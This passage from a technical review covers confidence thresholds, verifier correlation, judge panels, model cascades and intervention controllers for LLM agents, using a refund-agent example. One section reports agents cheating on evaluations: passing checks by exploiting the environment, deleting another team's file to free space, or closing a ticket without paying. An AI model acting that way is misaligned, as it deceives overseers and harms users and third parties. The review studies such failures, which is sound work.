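The evidence from forecasting is more favourable to search. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predict the outcomes of 150 prediction markets. The models made forecasts at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The searches returned only pages from before the forecast date. The score compares the model's Brier score with that of the market price:

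skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A skill of 0 means the model did as well as the market. Search improved the overall skill of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59, but the effect depended heavily on the subject:

| Category | Models that search helped | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
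| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest loss. Its political forecasts did as well as the market without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages may be more useful for some subjects than others. They give no confidence intervals and there were only 30 markets per category, so the small average losses in politics and science could be noise. The gains in macroeconomics and sports are much more convincing. Because skill is based on the Brier score, these results don't show whether calibration or discrimination improved.

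*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a much larger gain from search. Models were given statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and had to restore the confidence labels that scientists had assigned to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time on its own and 89.3% with search. Longer reasoning tended to make models more overconfident.

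But the labels are published, so a search could find the original sentence with its label attached. The test also measures whether a model can report how confident climate scientists are, not whether it knows how likely its own answer is to be right. It is good evidence that search helps a model look up expert confidence, but weak evidence that search corrects an agent's confidence in its own answers.

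### Why a threshold must change after a search

A confidence threshold chosen for answers from memory may be wrong for answers based on a search. The retrieved text can change the confidence score without changing the chance that the answer is right. The system also searches only on cases that failed the first threshold, and these tend to be harder.

Suppose the refund agent handles 100 requests and acts on any decision with a confidence of at least 0.80. These are invented numbers:

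| Stage | Threshold | Decisions accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.80 | 60 | 3 |
| After a search, same threshold | 0.80 | 30 | 9 |
| After a search, stricter threshold | 0.95 | 20 | 1 |

The shop chose a threshold of 0.80 because it gives an error rate of 5% among decisions accepted from memory. If the shop uses the same threshold after searching, it accepts 90 decisions in total, of which 12 (13%) are wrong. With the stricter threshold, it accepts 80, of which four (5%) are wrong, but people have to handle 20 requests instead of 10.

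None of these studies set a threshold without search and then applied it to answers with search, so the size of the error in practice is unknown. But there are strong reasons to expect an error. Kim and Kang's finding that a correction learned under one prompt failed under another also supports this expectation. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses separate thresholds before and after its search, and Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Jia and colleagues that sets both thresholds together, because the first determines which cases reach the second.

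### Missing knowledge and conflicting sources

An agent's confidence may be low because it lacks information or because its information conflicts. Searching more makes sense when information is missing, but when sources conflict, the agent needs to compare them, and another search may make things worse. For example, if the shop's site has an old policy page and a new one, a second search might find two more copies of the old page, making the wrong answer seem better supported.

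Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose detecting the two cases from a model's internal states. One probe would estimate how often a fact appeared in the training data, and another how evenly the data was split between different versions of it. A model that has seen almost nothing about the head coach of a small football club should search. If it has seen several names for Chelsea's coach, it should reason about which is the most recent, though it would still need to search if the club had changed coach since the model's training. They have not yet tested the two-probe system, only a simpler trigger for searching, on an old 7-billion-parameter model.

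*ERA* (2026) calculates a conflict score from two sets of belief, one for the model's memory and one for the retrieved passages. Each set divides a total of 1 between "supports an answer", "doesn't support an answer" and "undecided". The score adds up the products of the beliefs that contradict each other. For example, suppose memory has 0.8 on support, 0.1 against and 0.1 undecided, while the passages have 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2:

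conflict = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.57

If memory instead has 0.1 for support, 0.1 against and 0.8 undecided, the conflict is only (0.1 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.08, because memory holds too little evidence either way to contradict the passages much. An ordinary confidence score could be low in both cases.

Detecting a conflict doesn't show which source is right. Liu and colleagues train models to rely on their own knowledge when passages contradict each other. This may work for trivia, but it would be a poor rule for the refund agent, whose model may never have seen the shop's policy. Always trusting the retrieved text is no better. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes systems that faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article.

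*Don't Pick a Winner* argues against any fixed rule of this kind. It tests 13 methods on questions where only the supplied context changes, and that context can be right, wrong, mixed or missing. Rules that always favour the context, or always favour the model's own knowledge, do worse than a method that weighs both. Measuring how strongly the two disagree doesn't show which is right, because the disagreement is the same either way. The proposed method estimates how well the model knows each fact and lets the user set a prior for how far to trust the context before seeing the question.

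A simplified calculation shows why the prior matters. Suppose the evidence about a fact favours the model's memory by 4 to 1. If the shop gives its official policy page a prior of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 4 that the page is right, a probability of 83%. If the same claim comes from a customer forum with a prior of 0.30, the probability is about 10%.

The refund agent could compare sources by checking the dates on the two policy pages to see which applied when the customer bought the headphones. If that doesn't settle the question, the agent should pass both pages to a person. It should also record that the question is still open, because a guess saved to memory without a note that it is uncertain can look like a fact when the agent reads it later.

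## How verification works and why extra checks add less and less

Once the refund agent has decided that the headphones qualify, a verifier can check that decision before the refund goes out. Adding more checks usually helps, but much less than a simple calculation predicts, because the errors that pass one check often pass the next.

### Checks by execution and checks by another model

Some verifiers check an agent's work by running a program. A test suite runs the agent's code, a proof checker works through a formal proof, and a short script compares the purchase date with the time limit. Persuasive wording doesn't affect these checks, but they cover only what their designers specified. For example, a proof checker accepts a valid proof of a theorem that differs slightly from the one the user wanted.

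A check that compares only final answers can miss flawed reasoning. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a small model, adapted from Qwen2.5-7B, try hard geometry problems 16 times each, while a program compared its numerical answers with the reference. For 195 problems where at least one answer matched, GPT-5.4 then judged a derivation that had led to the right number. It found only 12 of the 195 derivations supported by the premises and rejected 181. GPT-5.4 can be wrong too, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they examined.

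Execution checks can also reject good work. For example, a grader whose answer key lists "1/2" may mark "0.5" wrong. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) compared rule-based graders with human labels on 5,556 mathematical answers. Exact text matching agreed with the human labels on 75.9% of the answers, and a version that ignored spacing and some formatting agreed on 89.5%.

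A second model can judge things that nobody has written code to check, such as whether a crackle in one ear counts as a fault. But it can make the same mistake as the agent. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found two common ways that model judges accept a flawed proof. The judge may repeat the bad step and agree with it, or it may fill a gap with its own argument and then approve the repaired proof. A stricter prompt doesn't easily fix this, because one that demanded step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs.

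How much verification helps also depends on the task. A finished sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and found that model verifiers helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions.

### What one check does to the odds

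Two rates describe a verifier. The true-accept rate, β, is the share of right answers that it accepts. The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share p of the agent's answers are right, the verifier accepts pβ right answers and (1 − p)α wrong ones, as shares of all cases. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

odds after = pβ / ((1 − p)α) = odds before × (β / α)

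Suppose the refund agent has made 200 decisions, half of them right. The verifier never rejects a right decision and lets 30% of errors through, so it accepts 100 right decisions and 30 wrong ones. Reliability rises from 50% among all decisions to 100/130, or 76.9%, among accepted ones. The odds that a decision is right rise from 1 to 3.33.

The share of accepted decisions that are right depends on the ratio of the two rates. A verifier that accepts 60% of right decisions and 60% of wrong ones doesn't improve that share. One that accepts 30% of right decisions and 9% of wrong ones has the same ratio as the verifier in the example, so its accepted decisions are also right 76.9% of the time. But it rejects 70 of the 100 right decisions, and the shop would have to pay people to handle them.

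### The Odds Law

In June 2026, Aksu, in *Odds Law*, worked out what happens when an answer must pass several checks. The law assumes that the checks err independently once it is settled whether the answer is right. Among wrong refund decisions, for example, passing one check must say nothing about the chance of passing the next. Each check then multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so it adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. For k equally good checks:

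ln(odds after k checks) = ln(odds before) + k · ln(β / α)

If each check accepts every correct answer and lets through 30% of errors, it adds ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20, to the log-odds that an accepted answer is correct. Two more checks cut the remaining errors roughly tenfold, and five raise the refund agent's accuracy on accepted answers from 50% to 99.8%.

This makes checking look very efficient. In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five checks raise reliability to 99.9%. Aksu estimates that majority voting among answers from the same solver would need about 1,400 samples to match that.

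Aksu also proves that however many verifiers look at the same evidence, together they can't do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. If the shop's policy page is out of date, ten verifiers that read it carefully will all apply the old rule. Aksu's companion system, Maestro Order, builds on the law. Aksu left the case of partly correlated checks as an open problem.

### Why surviving errors are the hardest to catch

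A month later, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proposed a correction to the Odds Law, which gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing a check. Han lets that chance vary between wrong answers.

Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong refund decisions (these numbers are also invented). Eighty are ordinary slips, each with a 15% chance of passing each check. The other 20 rest on a plausible misreading of the policy, and each has a 90% chance of passing. The average across all 100 is still 30%.

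| Wrong decisions | At the start | After one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slips | 80 | 12 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Plausible misreadings | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 18 | 14.9 |
| If every error had a 30% chance | 100 | 30 | 9 | 2.7 |

The first check misses 30% of the errors that reach it, the second misses 60%, and the third misses more than 80%, even though all three use the same verifier. By the third check, most of the easy errors are gone, and nearly all that remain are misreadings that the verifier tends to accept.

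For a verifier with no false rejections, Han's formula is

reliability after k checks = p / (p + (1 − p) · mₖ)

where mₖ is the average of αᵏ over the agent's wrong answers. If α is the same for every wrong answer, mₖ is just αᵏ and the formula reduces to the Odds Law. If α varies, mₖ is larger than that from the second check on. The Odds Law is therefore right for one check and too optimistic for any greater number.

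The size of the gap depends on how strongly two verdicts on the same wrong answer are correlated:

ρ = variance of α / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

Here ᾱ is the average false-accept rate. At ρ = 0 the checks are independent, and at ρ = 1 every repeat gives the same verdict. Han compares the two theories with even prior odds, an average false-accept rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.30:

| Checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation | Actual error rate relative to the independent prediction |
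|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | the same |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 times |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 times |

A shop that assumed the checks were independent would expect ten checks to leave about six wrong refunds per million accepted. Because the checks are correlated, there would be about 18,000. Going from five checks to ten cuts the error rate only from 4.7% to 1.8%, while independent checks would cut it by a factor of about 400.

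A developer can estimate the correlation by running the verifier just twice on each of a set of known errors. In Han's simulation, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true value was 0.30. The errors have to be the agent's own, since a verifier that is good at catching other systems' mistakes may be poor at catching this agent's.

### Blind spots and the ceiling on reliability

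Some errors may pass every time. Suppose that 10 of the agent's 100 wrong decisions are in the verifier's blind spot, and that the verifier always accepts the 100 right ones. Even an unlimited number of checks can remove only the other 90 errors, which leaves 100 right decisions out of 110:

maximum reliability = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 91%

If every check misses the same 10% of errors, even an unlimited number of checks multiplies the odds that a decision is right by at most 10. Two independent checks that each miss 30% of errors do better, multiplying those odds by about 11. An agent that starts out more reliable has a higher ceiling. If 90% of its decisions are right before checking, the same 10% blind spot caps its reliability at 98.9%.

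The ceiling is much harder to measure than the correlation. Han simulated one case in which 10% of errors always pass and another in which 10% have a 97% chance of passing each check. The ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the data looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error, and it took about 50 to tell them apart. The distinction matters less for a system with ten checks or fewer, because an error with a 97% chance of passing each check gets through all ten 74% of the time.

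### When more checks do harm

So far we have assumed that the verifier never rejects a right answer. Real verifiers do, and they may repeatedly reject some kinds of right answer. For example, a verifier could keep rejecting a correct refund decision that relies on an unusual clause while accepting a tidy decision based on the wrong rule.

Han works through a case in which a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, with both rates varying from answer to answer. Half the answers are right at the start. Han's assumptions also imply how many right answers get through, which the last column gives:

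| Checks | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers that pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 67% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 6% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 1% |

In this example, reliability peaks at five checks and then falls. Right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that almost always pass, so a long series of checks eventually removes right answers faster than wrong ones. The Odds Law would predict steady improvement because, on average, a check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

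Coverage falls well before reliability does. When reliability peaks at five checks, the system has already rejected 82% of its correct answers. A shop that looked only at the quality of accepted refunds could easily miss this.

### How correlated real checks are

The results of Aksu and Han are mathematical, and Han tested the estimation method only on simulated data. A real verifier's correlation could be much smaller than 0.30, or larger. There is good evidence that errors are shared, but most of it doesn't measure the exact quantity in Han's formula.

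The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study of self-checking by Tsui, cited by Han. On average, 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors, even though they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. Whether the models caught an error depended on where the answer came from as well as how hard it was to check.

Xin measured how the errors of one verifier cluster. In a common training method called GRPO, a model answers each question several times and a verifier scores every answer. Xin looked at 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematical questions and found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent cases:

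effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

Here one verifier judged eight answers, whereas the Odds Law concerns several checks on one answer. Xin acknowledges that the difficulty of the questions may explain some of the correlation. Even so, the correlation was near zero for answers with units attached and about 0.69 for answers containing square roots, which fits Han's assumption that false verdicts concentrate on certain cases.

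Evidence on ensembles of verifiers is partly synthetic too. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers with independent blind spots and rejected an answer if any of them flagged it. The effective blind-spot rate fell from 0.76 to 0.40. Independence alone would have brought it to about 0.24, but the verifiers also accepted some errors outside their blind spots. This method required four verifier calls per question. Perfect audits of a random 40% of cases used far fewer resources but helped far less, because most of the audited cases were ones the verifier could already judge.

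*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the best measurement for panels of real models. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

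The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine judges with the same individual error patterns, but whose errors were independent, would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings. Such disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but was still worth only 2.0 independent votes. All nine models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

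Better methods of combining the verdicts recover little of the loss. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's pattern of errors, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A formula that ignores the correlation also produces far too much confidence, because it counts nine similar verdicts as nine separate pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* notes that the combined verdict can then be wrong despite high confidence. This correlation between verdicts on the same answer is separate from the correlation between successive steps of a task.

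### Work that passes without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check without doing what the user wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

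In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would pass this every time, so running it again would be useless. Similarly, if the only check on the refund agent is whether the customer's ticket is closed, the agent could close the ticket without paying. Checking the payment record would catch this.

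### Verifiers that differ from the agent

Han concludes that once checks are strongly correlated, money is better spent on a different kind of verifier than on more of the same. The new verifier could be a model from another family or use different evidence.

Lu and colleagues measured how much more often a solver's answers were right after a verifier had filtered them, and their results support using a verifier from a different model family. The gain was largest with such a verifier and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more the solver's and verifier's own solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Self-checking was especially unhelpful for strong reasoning models. Qwen3 models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so there was little left for the same model to find by checking again.

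*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on questions about medical images and found that every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself, even though it didn't know which model had written it. The paper controlled for the possibilities that a verifier accepts nearly everything and that a model's errors are hard for any verifier to catch.

Using a verifier from a different model family does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on difficult mathematics. Of the three models whose solutions were compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the solutions in which both it and GPT-5 had the most trouble catching errors. Stronger models' errors were generally harder to catch. Kohli found that judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and the most correlated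 pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes.

These findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues studied whether a verifier shares the solver's errors, while Kohli studied whether judges share each other's. Strong evidence therefore supports replacing a self-check with a check by a model from another family, at least for open models. The evidence for adding a third and fourth family is much weaker.

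The theoretical case for changing the evidence or the method of checking is stronger, because doing so can get around Aksu's limit on verifiers that all read the same thing. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, tested a version of this in a puzzle game where two agents each knew some of the rules for sorting objects into bins. A program checked each proposed move against the game's rules, the messages so far and everything that followed logically from what the agent knew. With this check, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51% to 80%. The agent could propose up to four moves and take the first valid one, so the gain comes from the retries and the check together. GPT-4o is an old model and the game has unusually clear rules, but clear rules also cover much of a refund, such as dates, amounts and order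 numbers.

The model that produced an answer can also be a useful verifier if its job changes. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons. Competing answers show the verifier where to look, it can concentrate on one claim, and it can look up a source or do a calculation that the original attempt left out. People can also give it a checklist, including requirements that every attempt overlooked.

Varying the instructions appears to help too. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts to help GPT-OSS-120B find the mistakes in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest single prompt correctly identified 108, while 12 different prompts together caught nearly all of them. The search used those same proofs, so this result probably overstates how well the prompts would work on new ones. Some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a second set of 12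 calls, which accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. This improved smaller models' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on correct and flawed proofs) by up to 9.1%.

In the headphones case, a second model that rereads the same policy page is likely to repeat a misreading. A script that looks up the purchase date, or a search for a newer version of the page, has a better chance of catching it. The shop can compare these checks by testing each one on wrong decisions that its existing check accepted. A verifier's average false-accept rate across all errors is a poor guide to how it will perform on those decisions.

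## Routing and the choice of what to do next

When the refund agent has low confidence in a decision, or a check rejects it, the system needs a rule for what to do next. The simplest rule is to give the case to a stronger model. The agent could also search again, run another check, ask the customer, undo its last step or stop. The best choice depends on what each option would change.

### Routers and cascades

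A system with several models can pick one before any of them answers, which is routing in the narrow sense. It can also use a cascade, which runs a cheap model first and an expensive one only if the first answer looks unreliable. Routing usually requires only one model call, but the choice has to be based on the question alone. A cascade can also use the first answer and its confidence score to decide whether to escalate, but each escalation adds the cost of a second call.

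FrugalGPT, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), is an early cascade that selects both the models and the threshold after each one. RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues (2025), picks a model before any model answers. Its router learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers.

Because routers often pick the wrong model, *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the router return a set of models instead of one. An existing router scores each model, and an extra option, "none of them", gets 1 minus the highest score. The method uses labelled past questions to set the cut-off for entering the set, so that the set leaves out all the correct models on at most, say, 10% of questions. If no model is right, the set has to include "none of them". The chosen models answer and vote, and the system abstains if the set contains only "none of them".

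In tests with seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best single model averaged 57.1% over four benchmarks. The best ordinary router reached 60.9%, and adding RACER raised that to 62.1%. RACER's largest average gain, 3.6 points, came with a weaker router, MLPR. But MLPR's accuracy matches that of one candidate model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, on all four benchmarks, so it probably sent every question to that model. The gain over MLPR may therefore come mostly from letting several models vote.

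The 10% target limits how often the set lacks a right model, not how often the final answer is wrong. On a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, RACER kept misrouting below 10%, but its accuracy never exceeded 50.7%.

### Why low confidence is a poor reason to escalate

Suppose a shop can afford to send one of two queries to a stronger model:

| Query | Cheap model's chance of being right | Stronger model's chance | Gain from escalating |
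|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| B | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

A confidence threshold escalates A first, because the cheap model's confidence score for it is lower. The shop then pays for the stronger model and gains nothing, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a cascade loses in this way. It compares escalating the least confident answers with escalating the same number at random, averaged over every escalation rate from 0% to 100%. For two models,

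gain = p₁(1 − p₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions that the cheap model and the stronger model answer correctly. AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence score predicts whether its own answer is correct, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score predicts whether the stronger model's answer is correct.

Suppose the weaker model is right 60% of the time, the stronger model is right 80% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.80. The first term is then 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072. If the score is unrelated to the stronger model's errors, the second term is zero, and escalating by confidence beats escalating at random by 7.2 points. If the score predicts those errors just as well as the weaker model's, the second term is 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048, and the gain falls to 2.4 points. The score predicts the weaker model's errors equally well in both cases, but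 in the second, the questions it flags are mostly hard for both models.

Bouchard also tested cascades built from eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the scores were very accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by the models.

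### What a question is worth

Calling a stronger model is only one of the refund agent's options. It can answer now by paying or refusing the refund. It can search for the rule on faulty goods, check the order number against the payment record, or ask the customer whether the headphones also crackle on another phone. It can undo a refund to the wrong order before the money leaves, or stop and leave the case to a person.

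For searching, checking and asking, there is a standard way to compare the options. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under the agent's current beliefs b. The sum runs over the possible answers y to question q, and b_y is the agent's beliefs after answer y. Asking makes sense if VoI(q) exceeds the utility lost by asking. If no possible answer would change the action, the information has no value, however uncertain the agent is.

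Suppose the agent has found the right policy page and puts the chance that the headphones are faulty at 70%, and the chance that the customer's phone is to blame at 30%. Wrongly paying costs the shop $80, and wrongly refusing costs $120 in complaints and lost business. The expected loss is 0.3 × $80 = $24 if the agent pays now and 0.7 × $120 = $84 if it refuses, so without more information it should pay.

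The agent could first ask whether the headphones also crackle on the other phone. Suppose customers with faulty headphones say "yes" 90% of the time, and other customers 20% of the time. The agent would pay after "yes" and refuse after "no". It would then wrongly pay in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases and wrongly refuse in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, for an expected loss of 0.06 × $80 + 0.07 × $120 = $13.20. A technician's inspection would show for certain whether the headphones are faulty, but it costs $18.

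| Option | Expected loss afterwards | Value of information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the policy again | $24.00 | $0 | $0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Ask about the other phone | $13.20 | $10.80 | $2.00 | $8.80 |
| Have a technician inspect | $0 | $24.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 |

The agent should ask the customer. Searching costs almost nothing but would not help, because the agent is unsure about the headphones, not the policy. If the headphones cost $800 and everything else stayed the same, the inspection would have a net value of $66 and asking the customer only $25.60. The agent's confidence is 70% in both cases, so a rule based on confidence alone would treat both cases the same way.

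In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model do this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, assigns a probability to each possibility, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that mixed low-stakes and high-stakes questions, it scored 14.14 at one setting of the per-question penalty, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

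The method needs no threshold, but somebody still has to set a penalty for asking a question and for each kind of mistake. A shop manager can at least understand those penalties and dispute them. The probabilities are a bigger worry because they come from the model. If it is overconfident about what the customer wants, the formula will undervalue asking.

### Equal risk, different actions

Handing a case to a person or undoing a step may help without giving the agent any information. The relevant quantity for these actions is the intervention advantage, the expected gain from intervening now over carrying on. Lin and colleagues write it as

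Aᵢ(h) = E[U | do i, h] − E[U | continue, h]

where h is the history so far, i the intervention and U the utility, with costs included.

For example, two refund cases might each have an 80% chance of failing if the agent continues. In one, the agent has probably selected the wrong order but hasn't paid yet. In the other, it has probably sent the money to the wrong account, and nobody can get it back. A successful refund is worth $50 to the shop, and a person's time costs $10.

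Before the payment, a person would succeed 90% of the time, so handing over is worth 0.9 × $50 − $10 = $35. Carrying on is worth 0.2 × $50 = $10, so the advantage of handing over is $25. After the payment, a person can do no better than the agent, so handing over is worth 0.2 × $50 − $10 = $0 and its advantage is −$10. A risk score would be the same in both cases, even though handing over is worthwhile only before the payment, when the task is still recoverable.

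Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. They replayed runs by two small open agents up to a chosen point. From that same state, they tried carrying on, handing over to an expert, and quitting, to see which was best. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of states and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together across the whole risk scale.

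The researchers then trained two controllers with the same inputs and the same type of model. The first learned to predict failure, and the second learned to predict the utility of handing over. Regret, the average utility lost compared with the best action, was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged, because the states stayed in the same order.

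Those results used an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one triggered by failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two question-answering benchmarks. The training also needs an environment that can restart from the same state. A shop can't do that with real customers, so it would need a good simulator.

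An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted failure with an overall AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several facts, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the best version of the intervention. If p is the agent's failure rate, r the share of failures that the intervention rescues and d the share of successes it disrupts, then

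change in success = p · r − (1 − p) · d

so intervening helps only if p is above d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B had r = 12% and d = 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a small gain, and the full test found one of 2.8 points. Few shops would deploy an agent that fails so often, and for a more reliable agent the same intervention would do harm.

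*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also branches runs from the same state and counts rescues and harms separately. Otherwise, the success rate after an intervention can overstate its benefit, because many of those runs would have succeeded anyway. There is less direct evidence on recoverability itself. The review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that neither of two studies it compares varied reversibility while keeping the model, task and intervention fixed.

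### Controllers that combine several choices

PROUR, the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe, chooses at each step between acting, asking the user and checking facts with tools. It samples several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates a distribution pₖ over the next action under each. With H for entropy and p̄ for the average of the K distributions, it calculates

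disagreement between interpretations = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

uncertainty within interpretations = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

Suppose a customer writes "refund the ones I bought last month" after buying headphones and speakers. Half the interpretations lead to a refund for the headphones and half to a refund for the speakers, and the agent is certain what to do under each one. The disagreement between interpretations is ln 2, or 0.69, and the uncertainty within them is 0, so PROUR asks the customer. If every interpretation concerns the headphones but the agent is evenly split between refund and repair, the disagreement is 0 and the uncertainty within interpretations is 0.69, so PROUR looks up the policy or the order. If both values are high, PROUR asks the customer first, since the right thing to look up may depend on the answer.

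The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| System | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, but only asking the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, but only checking facts | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, with the choice made by a prompt | 25.8% | 23.4 |
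| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The uncertainty calculation adds only 2.4 points over prompting a model to choose, or about four of the 115 retail tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks. Training the small model that writes the questions contributes more of the gain, as the full system scored 22.5% when that model was untrained. The choice still seems worth making, since PROUR also improved results with stronger agents, raising success with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1% to 48.2%.

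*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (AUQ; Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a simpler choice between acting and thinking again. With every action, the agent states its confidence and the reason for any doubt, and both stay in its memory. If the confidence is below a threshold, often about 0.9, the agent drafts three new actions that address the stated doubt and picks the one with the best combination of agreement and confidence. If that action's combined score is still too low, the agent rereads its full history and tries again.

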